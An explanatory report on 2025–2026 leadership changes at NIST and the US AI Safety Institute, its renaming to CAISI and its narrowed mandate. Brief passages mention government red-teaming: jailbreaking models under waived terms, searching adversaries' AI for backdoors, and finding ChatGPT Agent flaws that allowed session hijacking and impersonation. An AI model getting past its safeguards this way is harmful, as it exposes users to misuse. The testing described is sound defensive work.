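# Leadership changes at NIST and the US AI Safety Institute in 2025

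## The two departures and who took over

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. It also houses a unit that the Biden administration set up as the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models and writes guidance for the companies that build them. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left on December 28, 2024, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure on February 5, 2025. Donald Trump became president between those dates, and in June 2025 his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

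Locascio and Kelly left close together, but Locascio had arranged her departure before the presidential election, while Kelly left after the new president had revoked the order behind much of the institute's work. Their posts also differed in who could fill them and how long they could lawfully stay empty.

### NIST and ANSI

NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. In *NIST's Alignment with Administration Priorities*, NIST officials Szakal and Sunder (2025) trace its role to the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress "fix the standard of weights and measures". Much of its work is laboratory science that other people's products depend on. For example, around the time Locascio left, NIST had developed a harmless piece of genetic material that manufacturers can use to calibrate bird flu tests.

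NIST's *Our Leadership Team* describes the agency as non-regulatory. It can publish methods, measurements and guidelines, but it cannot order companies to follow them. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary.

Locascio moved to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI's *Dr. Laurie E. Locascio Named President and CEO* (2024) describes the organization as a private non-profit that coordinates the country's system of voluntary standards. Its members include businesses, trade associations, standards developers, government agencies, and consumer and labor groups. It also represents the United States at the International Organization for Standardization. Unlike NIST, which employs scientists and answers to the commerce secretary, ANSI answers to its own board, and it had no authority over the AI Safety Institute.

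### What the institute could and could not do

Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that gave the Commerce Department a long list of tasks. The department created the AI Safety Institute the following month at Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* that the institute's purpose was to support the responsibilities the order had assigned to the department. Because the order assigned many of the tasks but the department set up the institute to carry them out, a later president could cancel the tasks without closing the institute.

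Kelly described the institute's work in July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the conversation as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The institute was building tests to run on new models before their release, writing guidance on how to test models and reduce their risks, and doing research to inform both. She said this combination was unusual for a government body but justified by the number of open questions, including why models produce some of their outputs. She focused on "frontier" models, the most capable at any given time, and said existing regulators already had powers over older uses of AI in areas such as lending and hiring.

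Some of the guidance had come out days before she spoke. One draft, on managing misuse risk, set out seven objectives and 21 practices to help developers stop people from using their models for cyberattacks or to make chemical and biological weapons. The institute gave the public 45 days to comment. It also drew on a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and civil society groups, which it had begun to divide into task forces on subjects such as biosecurity.

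Companies could ignore the institute's guidance or decline its tests. Kelly told her interviewer that the institute was not a regulatory organization, which she presented as an advantage because it could move quickly and work across government. She expected companies to cooperate because a serious accident could set back the whole industry.

Testing therefore depended on agreements with the companies, because the government had no legal right to special access without their consent. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. A NIST (2026) briefing from March of that year describes the unit's memoranda of understanding with three frontier laboratories. Under these, its staff got privileged access to models before and after deployment, and shared their results with the developer in confidence to help it improve its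 safeguards. The companies also waived their terms of service so that testers could "jailbreak" a model, meaning trick it into doing what its safeguards should prevent.

### Two kinds of appointment

The NIST director is also under secretary of commerce for standards and technology. The president nominates the director and the Senate must confirm the choice, which can take a long time. Biden first nominated Locascio in July 2021 and again in January 2022, and the Senate confirmed her that April, according to a report on her resignation by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

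Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly as the institute's director in February 2024, a post that did not require Senate confirmation. She named Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer at the same time and added five more people in April. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the five's duties in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Official | Post at the institute | Main duties | Background |
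|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Leading the institute and coordinating with the rest of government | Economic policy aide to President Biden |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Running the technical programs | NIST scientist who led work on the AI Risk Management Framework |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Designing and conducting tests of frontier models, especially for national security risks | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, formerly at OpenAI |
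| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Shaping the institute's strategy and explaining it to outsiders | Head of an AI division at the University of Southern California |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Overseeing operations and coordinating staff | Deputy chief operating officer of another Commerce Department agency |
| Rob Reich | Senior advisor | Leading work with civil society groups | Political science professor at Stanford |
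| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Working with foreign counterparts and standards bodies | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office |

Christiano was the best known of them among AI researchers. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Kelly cited his presence in arguing that the institute could attract people who could earn far more at private companies.

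This way of appointing people let Raimondo assemble a leadership team in a few months. It also let her successor appoint a new director without Senate confirmation, or leave the post vacant.

### Locascio's exit and her successors

ANSI needed a new chief executive because Joe Bhatia, who had led it for nearly two decades, was retiring at the end of 2024. Its board elected Locascio at a special meeting on October 7, and ANSI announced the choice the next day. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the move to Nextgov/FCW that week and said Locascio would remain NIST director until January (*NIST director to exit in January*).

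The presidential election was four weeks away, so Locascio's resignation cannot have been a response to Trump's victory or his administration's actions. The approaching election may still have influenced her decision. The two confirmed directors before her, Willie May and Walter Copan, had each left in the January when a new president took office, and she could reasonably have expected a short stay under a Republican. But she has not publicly given that as a reason, and Bhatia's retirement explains the timing well enough.

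Sources differ slightly on the day she left. NIST's January newsletter for congressional readers (2025) gives December 28, while ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2025) dates her successor's service from January 1, the day her new job began. NIST is the better authority on its own post, and the difference has no legal effect.

That successor was Charles Romine, a mathematician who had run NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and was now its associate director for laboratory programs, who traditionally stands in when the agency has no director. Both NIST and ANSI called Romine the acting director. But NIST's official list, *Directors of the National Bureau of Standards*, adds that he was "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of the office. Non-exclusive duties are those the law does not reserve for the director, and they are the only ones a stand-in who is not formally an acting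 officer may carry out. NIST used the same wording for James Olthoff, who filled the gap after Copan left in 2021.

Romine served for less than a month. By January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, NIST listed Craig Burkhardt, a lawyer rather than a scientist, as acting director. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt*, he had been the department's chief counsel for technology from 2003 to 2006 and had otherwise worked in private practice. As chief counsel, he supervised legal services for NIST's investigation of the World Trade Center disaster. Trump's White House appointed him deputy director, and he became acting director because the top post was vacant. He replaced Romine, a career NIST official, without a Senate vote.

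He held the acting post until June 30, 2026, when Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took the oath as director. By then, NIST had been without a confirmed director for 18 months, compared with nine months in 2017 and 15 months in 2021 and 2022. Deputies ran the agency for even longer, more than two years, between September 2007 and November 2009.

### How long an acting director may serve

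In February 2025 Axios reported that Burkhardt could serve for 210 days after the vacancy arose, until roughly August, but a different limit applied to him. The 210-day limit is the ordinary one under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the law on temporary replacements for officials who need Senate confirmation.

The law allows more time when a new president takes office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, says in *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* that the limit is 300 days for any post that is vacant during the 60 days after the inauguration. Under 5 U.S.C. § 3349a, as FindLaw reproduces it, the usual 210 days begin 90 days after the inauguration or 90 days after the vacancy, whichever is later. Locascio's post was already vacant when Trump took office on January 20, 2025, so the 210 days began on April 20 and ended on November 16, about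 three months later than Axios had estimated. The deadline is the same whether Locascio left on December 28 or January 1.

A nomination extends the period again, because the acting official may stay while the Senate considers a president's first or second nominee for the post. *Trump Nominates Engineer Arvind Raman as Next NIST Director* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that Congress received Raman's nomination on October 2, 2025, more than six weeks before Burkhardt's 300 days ran out. If the Senate had returned the nomination, a further 210 days would have started on the date of its return. Instead, a Senate committee approved Raman on March 12, 2026, and the full Senate confirmed him on May 18, according to MeriTalk. Burkhardt therefore stayed within the time limits at least until the Senate's vote.

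Joining NIST after Locascio left did not disqualify him. Under the law, the "first assistant" to a vacant office takes over by default, and the Government Accountability Office accepts that someone who becomes first assistant after the vacancy arises can still serve. The law does not define "first assistant," but a deputy director is the natural candidate.

Under these rules, if an official performs the director's exclusive duties without valid authority, those actions have no legal effect, and nobody can ratify them afterwards. But the rules cover only posts that need a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. Kelly's was not one of them, so the administration had no deadline for replacing her.

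### Kelly's exit

Kelly had closer ties to Biden's AI policy than Locascio did. Before joining the institute, she was his special assistant for economic policy, and an administration official told TIME that she had worked on his executive order on AI from the beginning. Trump revoked that order when he took office on January 20, 2025. On February 5, Kelly wrote on LinkedIn that she was leaving that day, almost exactly a year after her appointment.

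In her statement, she wrote that she was confident that "AISI's future is bright" and that its mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation". A report carried by Insurance Journal quoted no explanation for her decision and said she had not immediately responded to a request for comment. It added that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear.

Her reasons for leaving therefore remain unknown. Officials may have asked her to leave, she may have objected to the change of policy, or she may have planned to go anyway. The change of administration is a plausible explanation, because new administrations often replace their predecessors' appointees and she had helped write the revoked order, but this is an inference from her position and the date.

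Elizabeth Kelly later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models the institute had agreed to test. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, a speaker biography from a conference organizer, gives her title there as Head of Beneficial Deployments. It does not explain why she left the government.

### Who ran the institute after Kelly

After Kelly left, the Commerce Department did not publicly confirm another director until Chris Fall in April 2026, about 14 months later. It is harder to establish who was in charge in the meantime.

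The institute remained inside NIST, so Burkhardt was at the top of its formal chain of command, but there is little sign that he ran it from day to day. His official biography from his time as acting director mentions his two NIST titles and no role at the institute. In June 2025 he gave NIST's outside advisory committee a slide presentation, Burkhardt (2025), *NIST Announcements*, covering both the agency's leadership changes and the institute's new name. He listed seven officials in new or acting roles, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel, but no head of the institute.

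NIST's leadership page, updated in February 2026, also lists no director for the institute. This is weaker evidence, since the page covers only the agency's most senior managers and might have left out the institute's director anyway. The most specific clue is the March 2026 NIST briefing, which introduced the unit through its chief of staff, Andrew Kane. A chief of staff can run an organization in practice, but NIST did not describe Kane as director or acting director, and the briefing does not show how long he had held the job.

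The department handled the next vacancy more openly. When Fall resigned in July 2026, a spokesperson said that Raman would continue to oversee the unit and also serve as its acting director, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Overseeing the unit and directing it were separate roles, though one person could hold both. Burkhardt clearly oversaw the unit in 2025, but NIST's published documents from the time do not show that he also directed it, and they do not name anyone else who did.

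## The case that the institute was losing its capacity

From February to May 2025, many observers saw Kelly's resignation as one sign of a wider decline at the institute. They expected it to lose most of its staff, and they thought the new administration had already sidelined it and would soon abandon its purpose. Two weeks after she left, reports of mass firings at NIST seemed to prove them right.

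### Why critics expected a decline

The argument started from how new the institute was. Agencies can fire federal workers far more easily while they are probationary, usually for the first year or two of a job. On Trump's first day in office, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, sent a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing such workers. Virtually all of the institute's staff were probationary, according to *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Cost-cutting that wasn't aimed at AI could therefore have emptied the institute.

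The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, made the case most forcefully in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that because the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, most of the NIST experts who understood the gravest risks had just arrived from private companies. He argued that dismissing them would save very little money and would deprive the government of the "eyes and ears" it needed to notice when AI might contribute to a nuclear or biological threat. Green-Lowe took no position on firing probationary workers elsewhere and asked only for exceptions at NIST.

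Others worried that the losses would be hard to reverse. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, an article for the national security law site Lawfare, pointed out that private laboratories pay much more than the government. Specialists who saw recent recruits dismissed might not apply. The Biden administration had reported hiring 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 in the year to September 2025. Frazier thought the layoffs jeopardized that effort.

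Frazier also anticipated the argument from the administration's supporters that removing cautious staff would speed up American AI. He replied that NIST mostly does technical work on policies that other officials set, so dismissing its scientists would make the president's own goals harder to reach. This reply is more persuasive for NIST as a whole than for the institute. Frazier himself found cuts at the institute less surprising, because Biden had created it to pursue a risk-focused approach that the new administration had rejected.

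In the Fortune article *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". The article quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. It also quoted Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the cuts "a gift to China".

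Former Commerce Department officials agreed. Jim Secreto, Raimondo's former deputy chief of staff, said in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that even a new policy would need skilled, nonpartisan staff to carry it out. Another former official, unnamed in the article, expected little short-term harm but thought it would become dangerous for the government to know less about the most powerful models.

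Most of these critics either campaigned for AI safety or had served under Raimondo, so they had reason to value the institute. That does not weaken their arguments about recruitment or expertise. But their predictions were based on press reports of a plan and could be no more reliable than those reports.

### The Paris summit

The first public sign of trouble came before the reports of layoffs. On February 7, two days after Kelly announced her exit, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the institute's technical staff would not attend the summit on February 10 and 11. About 100 countries were due to take part. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, and the White House sent two of its own technology officials, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan. Parker had earlier warned of a shortage of AI talent in government,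 and Frazier cited her when he argued against the layoffs.

The absence mattered because working with other governments had been one of the institute's main tasks. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk he gave after leaving his post as senior advisor, Reich (2025) recalled helping to launch a network of AI safety institutes with ten founding government members in San Francisco in November 2024. Less than three months later, the American institute had no staff at the next major summit.

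Still, the administration had not singled the institute out. According to Reuters, it canceled plans for officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to attend, including the institute's representatives. The choice of delegates is at least as consistent with the White House wanting to run the delegation itself as with a deliberate snub.

Vance's speech in Paris is better evidence of a change in direction. He said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI development. Axios reported that observers took the speech to mean the institute's focus would change even if it kept all its staff. Britain also declined to sign, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the body would no longer work on bias or disinformation.

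### The planned cuts and the actual ones

On February 19, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that all its probationary employees expected to be fired. The 497 were about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees and included 74 postdoctoral researchers. They also included 57% of the staff working on incentives for manufacturers and 67% of those working on research and development in the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States.

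Axios wrote that the cuts meant the AI Safety Institute was "gutted", though it gave no figure for the institute. That would have been the result if NIST had dismissed every probationary employee.

Bloomberg's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious. It put the number of dismissals at up to roughly 500 and said some employees had already received verbal notice. But some of its sources said officials had not yet decided how many to dismiss, and the article said only that the institute's staff "could" face cuts.

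Commentators repeated the story with less caution. Two days later, Frazier wrote that Trump had "announced" the plan, although both outlets had relied on anonymous sources. He also treated the 500 as AI experts and compared them with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022, but many of the 500 worked on semiconductor subsidies.

The dismissals came on March 3. Axios reported the next day that NIST had let go 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number it had forecast. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and none were technical staff. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) added that the institute had so far escaped cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation.

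Axios gave three reasons for this: objections from Congress, support for the institute in the technology industry, and its staff's technical expertise. According to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025), Republican senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran had opposed gutting the agency. The administration had also softened its original instruction. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that by March 6 the administration had added a paragraph to the personnel memo saying that it was not directing agencies to fire probationary staff.

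The February reports are still good evidence that NIST had prepared for cuts on that scale. Two news organizations published nearly the same number on the same day, though their sources may have overlapped, and some employees had already received notice. Anonymous officials can describe a plan accurately without knowing whether their superiors will approve it, and publishing the plan can change the outcome by giving opponents time to object. The smaller number of dismissals therefore does not show that the earlier reports were false.

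The reports also could not establish a motive. In February, Axios wrote that it was unclear whether the administration was targeting the institute for its work or cutting the employees who were easiest to fire. The administration could have tried to close the institute by using the probationary rules to remove nearly all its staff, but it did not, which points to the second explanation.

### Which leaders left

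People could also leave the institute without being dismissed. At least three of the seven officials who led it in 2024 had left by March 10, 2025.

| Official | What happened | When | Where next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Reich | Left at the end of a planned loan | January 17, 2025 | Stanford University |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Left for reasons she has not made public | February 5, 2025 | Later Anthropic |
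| Elham Tabassi | Left NIST for a new job | By March 10, 2025 | Brookings Institution, a think tank |
| Adam Russell | Left at the end of a loan | Unclear | University of Southern California, then on loan to the National Science Foundation |
| Paul Christiano | Stayed | Still there in 2026 | Also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026 |
| Mara Campbell | No longer chief of staff by March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
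| Mark Latonero | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Nothing suggests that the government dismissed Reich, Tabassi or Russell. Reich left largely because his placement was ending. Stanford had lent him to the government, and Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments* described the placement in advance as lasting nine months. He started in April 2024 and left in January 2025, on the last Friday before the inauguration. Russell had also come on loan, from the University of Southern California, according to *Adam Russell*, a staff biography from the university's Information Sciences Institute. Borrowing people let the institute hire quickly and cheaply, but it meant that some of its leaders would soon leave regardless of who won the election.

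Brookings (2025) announced Tabassi's appointment on January 30, almost three weeks before the first reports of the layoffs, and she started on March 10. The announcement called her NIST's chief AI advisor and did not mention the institute, so she may already have given up her role there. Either way, NIST lost a scientist with more than 25 years in the civil service.

The change of administration may still have influenced people who left by choice, who would not appear in a count of dismissals. Reich said he had seriously considered staying. He decided against it partly because he wanted to spend the rest of his sabbatical on other projects, and partly because he could not tell in January what would happen to the institute.

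The clearest evidence against a general exodus is that Christiano stayed, since he was the official most closely tied to testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation described him in 2026 as a senior technical advisor who had worked at the institute under both administrations. After joining the foundation's board, however, he was to recuse himself from all model evaluations.

There appears to be no reliable public count of the institute's staff for early 2025. Reich remembered 20 to 25 people at a team retreat in the summer of 2024, and the team kept growing that year. The 497 people in the reported plan were about 20 times as many as had attended the retreat. In his March 2025 talk, he said that the "vast majority" of those hired under Biden were still there, and that the few who had left did so voluntarily. He knew the staff well, but he had been gone for almost two months and said he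 was speaking only to the best of his knowledge.

Without a headcount, nobody outside the government can calculate what share of its expertise the institute lost. Even five resignations would have been a serious loss for a team that small.

### The consortium's new agreement

The institute also depended on the outside partners in its consortium, who joined by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had changed the agreement's terms.

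The original terms reflected Biden's priorities. The Federal Register (2023) notice invited organizations to join and contribute technical expertise, products, data or models that would help make AI systems safe and trustworthy. In its own announcement, NIST listed the expertise it expected, including measurement, system design and "responsible AI".

Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, summarized Wired's findings about the new version of the agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier version had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs. The new language echoed Trump's January executive order, which called for AI systems free from "ideological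 bias or engineered social agendas".

Smith, who directs a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that bias is a measurable technical fault. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT with ten varieties of English. Compared with its replies to standard American and British English, its replies to the other varieties showed 9% lower comprehension and were 25% worse for demeaning content. She argued that a consortium treating such research as ideological would overlook products that worked badly for many of their users.

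Smith took her account of the new wording from Wired rather than from the agreement itself. NIST's 2023 announcement independently confirms that "responsible AI" was among the original terms, and the agency's later decisions are consistent with the reported change. In 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and said the group would focus on innovation and adoption.

Removing "AI fairness" from the list of what members should be able to contribute did not forbid anyone to study it. The agreement also governed outside partners and did not specify which models the institute's own staff should test or for what dangers. The revision shows that NIST had changed its priorities, but not that the institute had lost capacity.

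### What had held up by the end of May

The predicted mass dismissals had not happened. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts, though the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget. The critics were right that the institute was vulnerable, but they underestimated how many Republicans and technology companies would defend it.

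The case was stronger on leadership. The institute had lost its director and at least one other senior official within three weeks, and Kelly had no publicly named successor. Even if nobody was fired, these departures hurt the institute, which had relied on well-known people to attract staff and win companies' trust.

The evidence on the institute's standing was mixed. A spokesperson for Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Axios in February that the institute rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing. Axios also reported that an early draft of the announcement renaming the institute left its responsibilities largely unchanged, including work with other countries. The draft makes the institute's absence from Paris look more like a temporary exclusion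 than the end of its international role.

The critics' case was strongest on the institute's purpose, since Vance's speech and the new consortium agreement both showed the administration turning away from safety and fairness as Biden's officials had understood them. Neither settled whether the government would learn less about the most powerful models. That depended on the tests the institute went on to run.

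## The case that the work continued with a narrower purpose

The institute kept testing models after Kelly left, but from June 2025 it did so under a new name and new instructions. Some observers concluded that its important work had survived, while others thought the work now had a different purpose. Both groups based their views on the Commerce Department's announcement of the change.

### The June 2025 announcement

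According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), released on June 3, Lutnick planned to "reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would stay inside NIST and work with other parts of the department, including the bureau that controls exports of sensitive technology. It would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

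The word "Safety" may have been dropped from the name late. Five days earlier, two people familiar with the plans had told Axios that the unit would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership.

Lutnick also spoke about the change at a gala in Washington on June 3. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted him as describing a place where people would "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". The network, which hosted the gala, wrote that Trump was closing Biden's institute. That overstates the change, since the unit stayed in NIST and kept its agreements with companies.

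The department gave CAISI six functions:

1. Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. These tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
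3. Assess what American and adversary AI systems can do, how widely foreign systems are spreading, and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to get around a system's protections.
5. Develop and run tests with other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
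6. Represent the United States abroad, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The unit changed its name again in 2026, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses nearly the same wording to describe the unit's role, with "SI" in place of "AI".

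### How the mandate compared with 2024

The institute had set out its earlier purpose in a May 2024 strategic vision, based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It wanted to remedy the lack of standard measurements for frontier models, immature testing methods and limited international coordination on safety. The Commerce Department argued when introducing the document that "safety fosters innovation".

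| Function in June 2025 | The institute's work in 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards for AI security | Guidelines on testing models and reducing their risks | Kept, with "security" in place of "safety" |
| Voluntary agreements, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and tests for similar risks | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks |
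| Comparing American and adversary AI | No clear counterpart | New |
| Finding backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No clear counterpart | New |
| Testing with other agencies | A taskforce of defense, energy, homeland security and health agencies | Kept |
| Opposing foreign regulation and promoting American standards | Work with foreign counterparts on reducing risks | New purpose |
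| No counterpart | Research on the science of AI safety, and work with civil society groups | Left unsaid |

Much of the national security work predated Trump's second term. In November 2024, the Biden administration put the institute in charge of a taskforce for joint research and testing on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST later added a note that the taskforce had continued to expand under CAISI and included more than ten agencies by May 2026.

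The omissions in the June statement are harder to interpret. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. The department did not mention civil society, fairness, or testing models before their release, although the existing agreements provided for such testing. It did not prohibit work in these areas, but an agency with a small staff tends to do what its superiors have listed, so the omissions probably mattered.

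### Two incompatible defenses

Lutnick presented the change as a correction. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

This is a poor description of the institute, which had no regulatory power, and Lutnick gave no example of a product it had censored or delayed. He may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy in general. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the following month, said that Biden's executive order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That charge is easier to defend because it is about what might have followed.

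Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the change for nearly the opposite reason. In February, its president, Brad Carson, had called the planned cuts a gift to China. MacKenzie quoted him in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited this to support from both parties, industry and the public. He also praised the decision to examine domestic as well as foreign models, and said Congress now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

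Lutnick and Carson both approved of the new center, but their accounts of the old institute conflict. If it had been a cover for censorship, its core mission should not have continued. Carson's account fits the table better, at least for guidelines, testing and work with other agencies. But he had a reason to stress continuity, because his group wanted Congress to fund the unit and Republican votes would be easier to win for a body that Trump's own commerce secretary had endorsed. His statement also omitted the instruction to oppose foreign regulation, which is hard to describe as part of the original mission.

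### Carvão's objection

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive and a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, became more critical over a month. The day after the announcement, he wrote in *From safety to secure innovation* that CAISI had kept some of the institute's core objectives and was well placed to develop standards with industry. He noticed a contradiction in Lutnick's statement, which promised to free innovators from standards and then to hold their systems to "our national security standards". His main reservation was that security covers technical and operational weaknesses, while safety can also include AI's effects on society. He wanted Congress to write the unit's mission into law and fund it permanently.

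By July 2025, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka were arguing in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the new name marked a deeper change in national priorities, from reducing long-term risks and holding companies accountable to favoring innovation, speed and competitiveness. They saw the influence of industry in this change. In March, OpenAI had proposed that the government reimagine the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" for AI companies.

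They also analyzed the 10,068 public comments that the White House received on its planned AI strategy. Among large technology companies, 41% of submissions favored faster development with fewer restraints. Close to 94% of civil society respondents emphasized the public interest, responsible AI and safety. These figures show a real division between the two groups, but they don't measure what the wider public thought of CAISI, because the respondents chose to comment and were addressing a different question, before the renaming.

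The sixth function is good evidence for Carvão's view. In 2024, the institute worked with other governments to reduce AI risks, and in 2025 the department told it to resist their rules. CAISI's later priorities also support this view. NIST listed five in its March 2026 briefing, and safety was not among them. They were spreading the use of AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. Cooperation with other countries continued, however. NIST's list of the unit's more recent publications includes testing practices from an international network on AI measurement and evaluation.

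Carvão and his coauthors were less convincing about catastrophic risks. They associated the word "safety" with preventing catastrophic threats and worried that a focus on security would be too narrow. Yet biological and chemical weapons were among the gravest dangers the institute had worked on, and the department kept both in the institute's work. The department did not define "demonstrable risks", a phrase that might exclude dangers testers could not yet reproduce.

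The resemblance between OpenAI's "front door" and the department's "primary point of contact" suggests, but does not prove, that officials had listened to the company. It also helps explain why the institute survived, since companies that wanted one office to deal with had an interest in keeping it open and staffed with people who understood their models.

### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. CAISI appears in 16 recommendations in the copy reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration wanted CAISI to lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the models' developers. The risks now included nuclear and radiological weapons and explosives, which the June statement had not named. The administration also wanted CAISI to lead assessments of adversaries' AI and examine Chinese models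 for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

It had a supporting role in other recommendations. It would help write standards for high-security data centers, prepare responses to AI incidents, and share information about threats to critical infrastructure. It would also publish guidance for federal agencies that wanted to run their own tests, and it would hold meetings for agencies and outside researchers at least twice a year.

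Parts of the plan suggest that the administration cared about more than speed. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which Kelly had named as an open question a year earlier. It proposed a research program on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, in collaboration with CAISI. But it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The administration kept the technical side of safety and discarded much of the social side, which is close to the distinction Carvão drew in June.

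The plan also urged federal agencies, including NIST and CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. Five months earlier, NIST had been preparing to dismiss its newest employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to help deliver the plan as federal employees, guest researchers or nonprofit partners. However, the plan only made recommendations, and it could not provide money that Congress had not approved.

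### Security tests with OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 25, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, working together, had found security problems in both companies' systems. NIST said CAISI had been helping American developers in this area "for the last year". About eight months of that year came before the renaming, so NIST treated the earlier and later work as one program.

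The companies had described the work two weeks before. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) said the American unit had been testing its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year. In July, CAISI began a new kind of task, looking for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Its staff had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company also described tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, but the UK institute carried those out.

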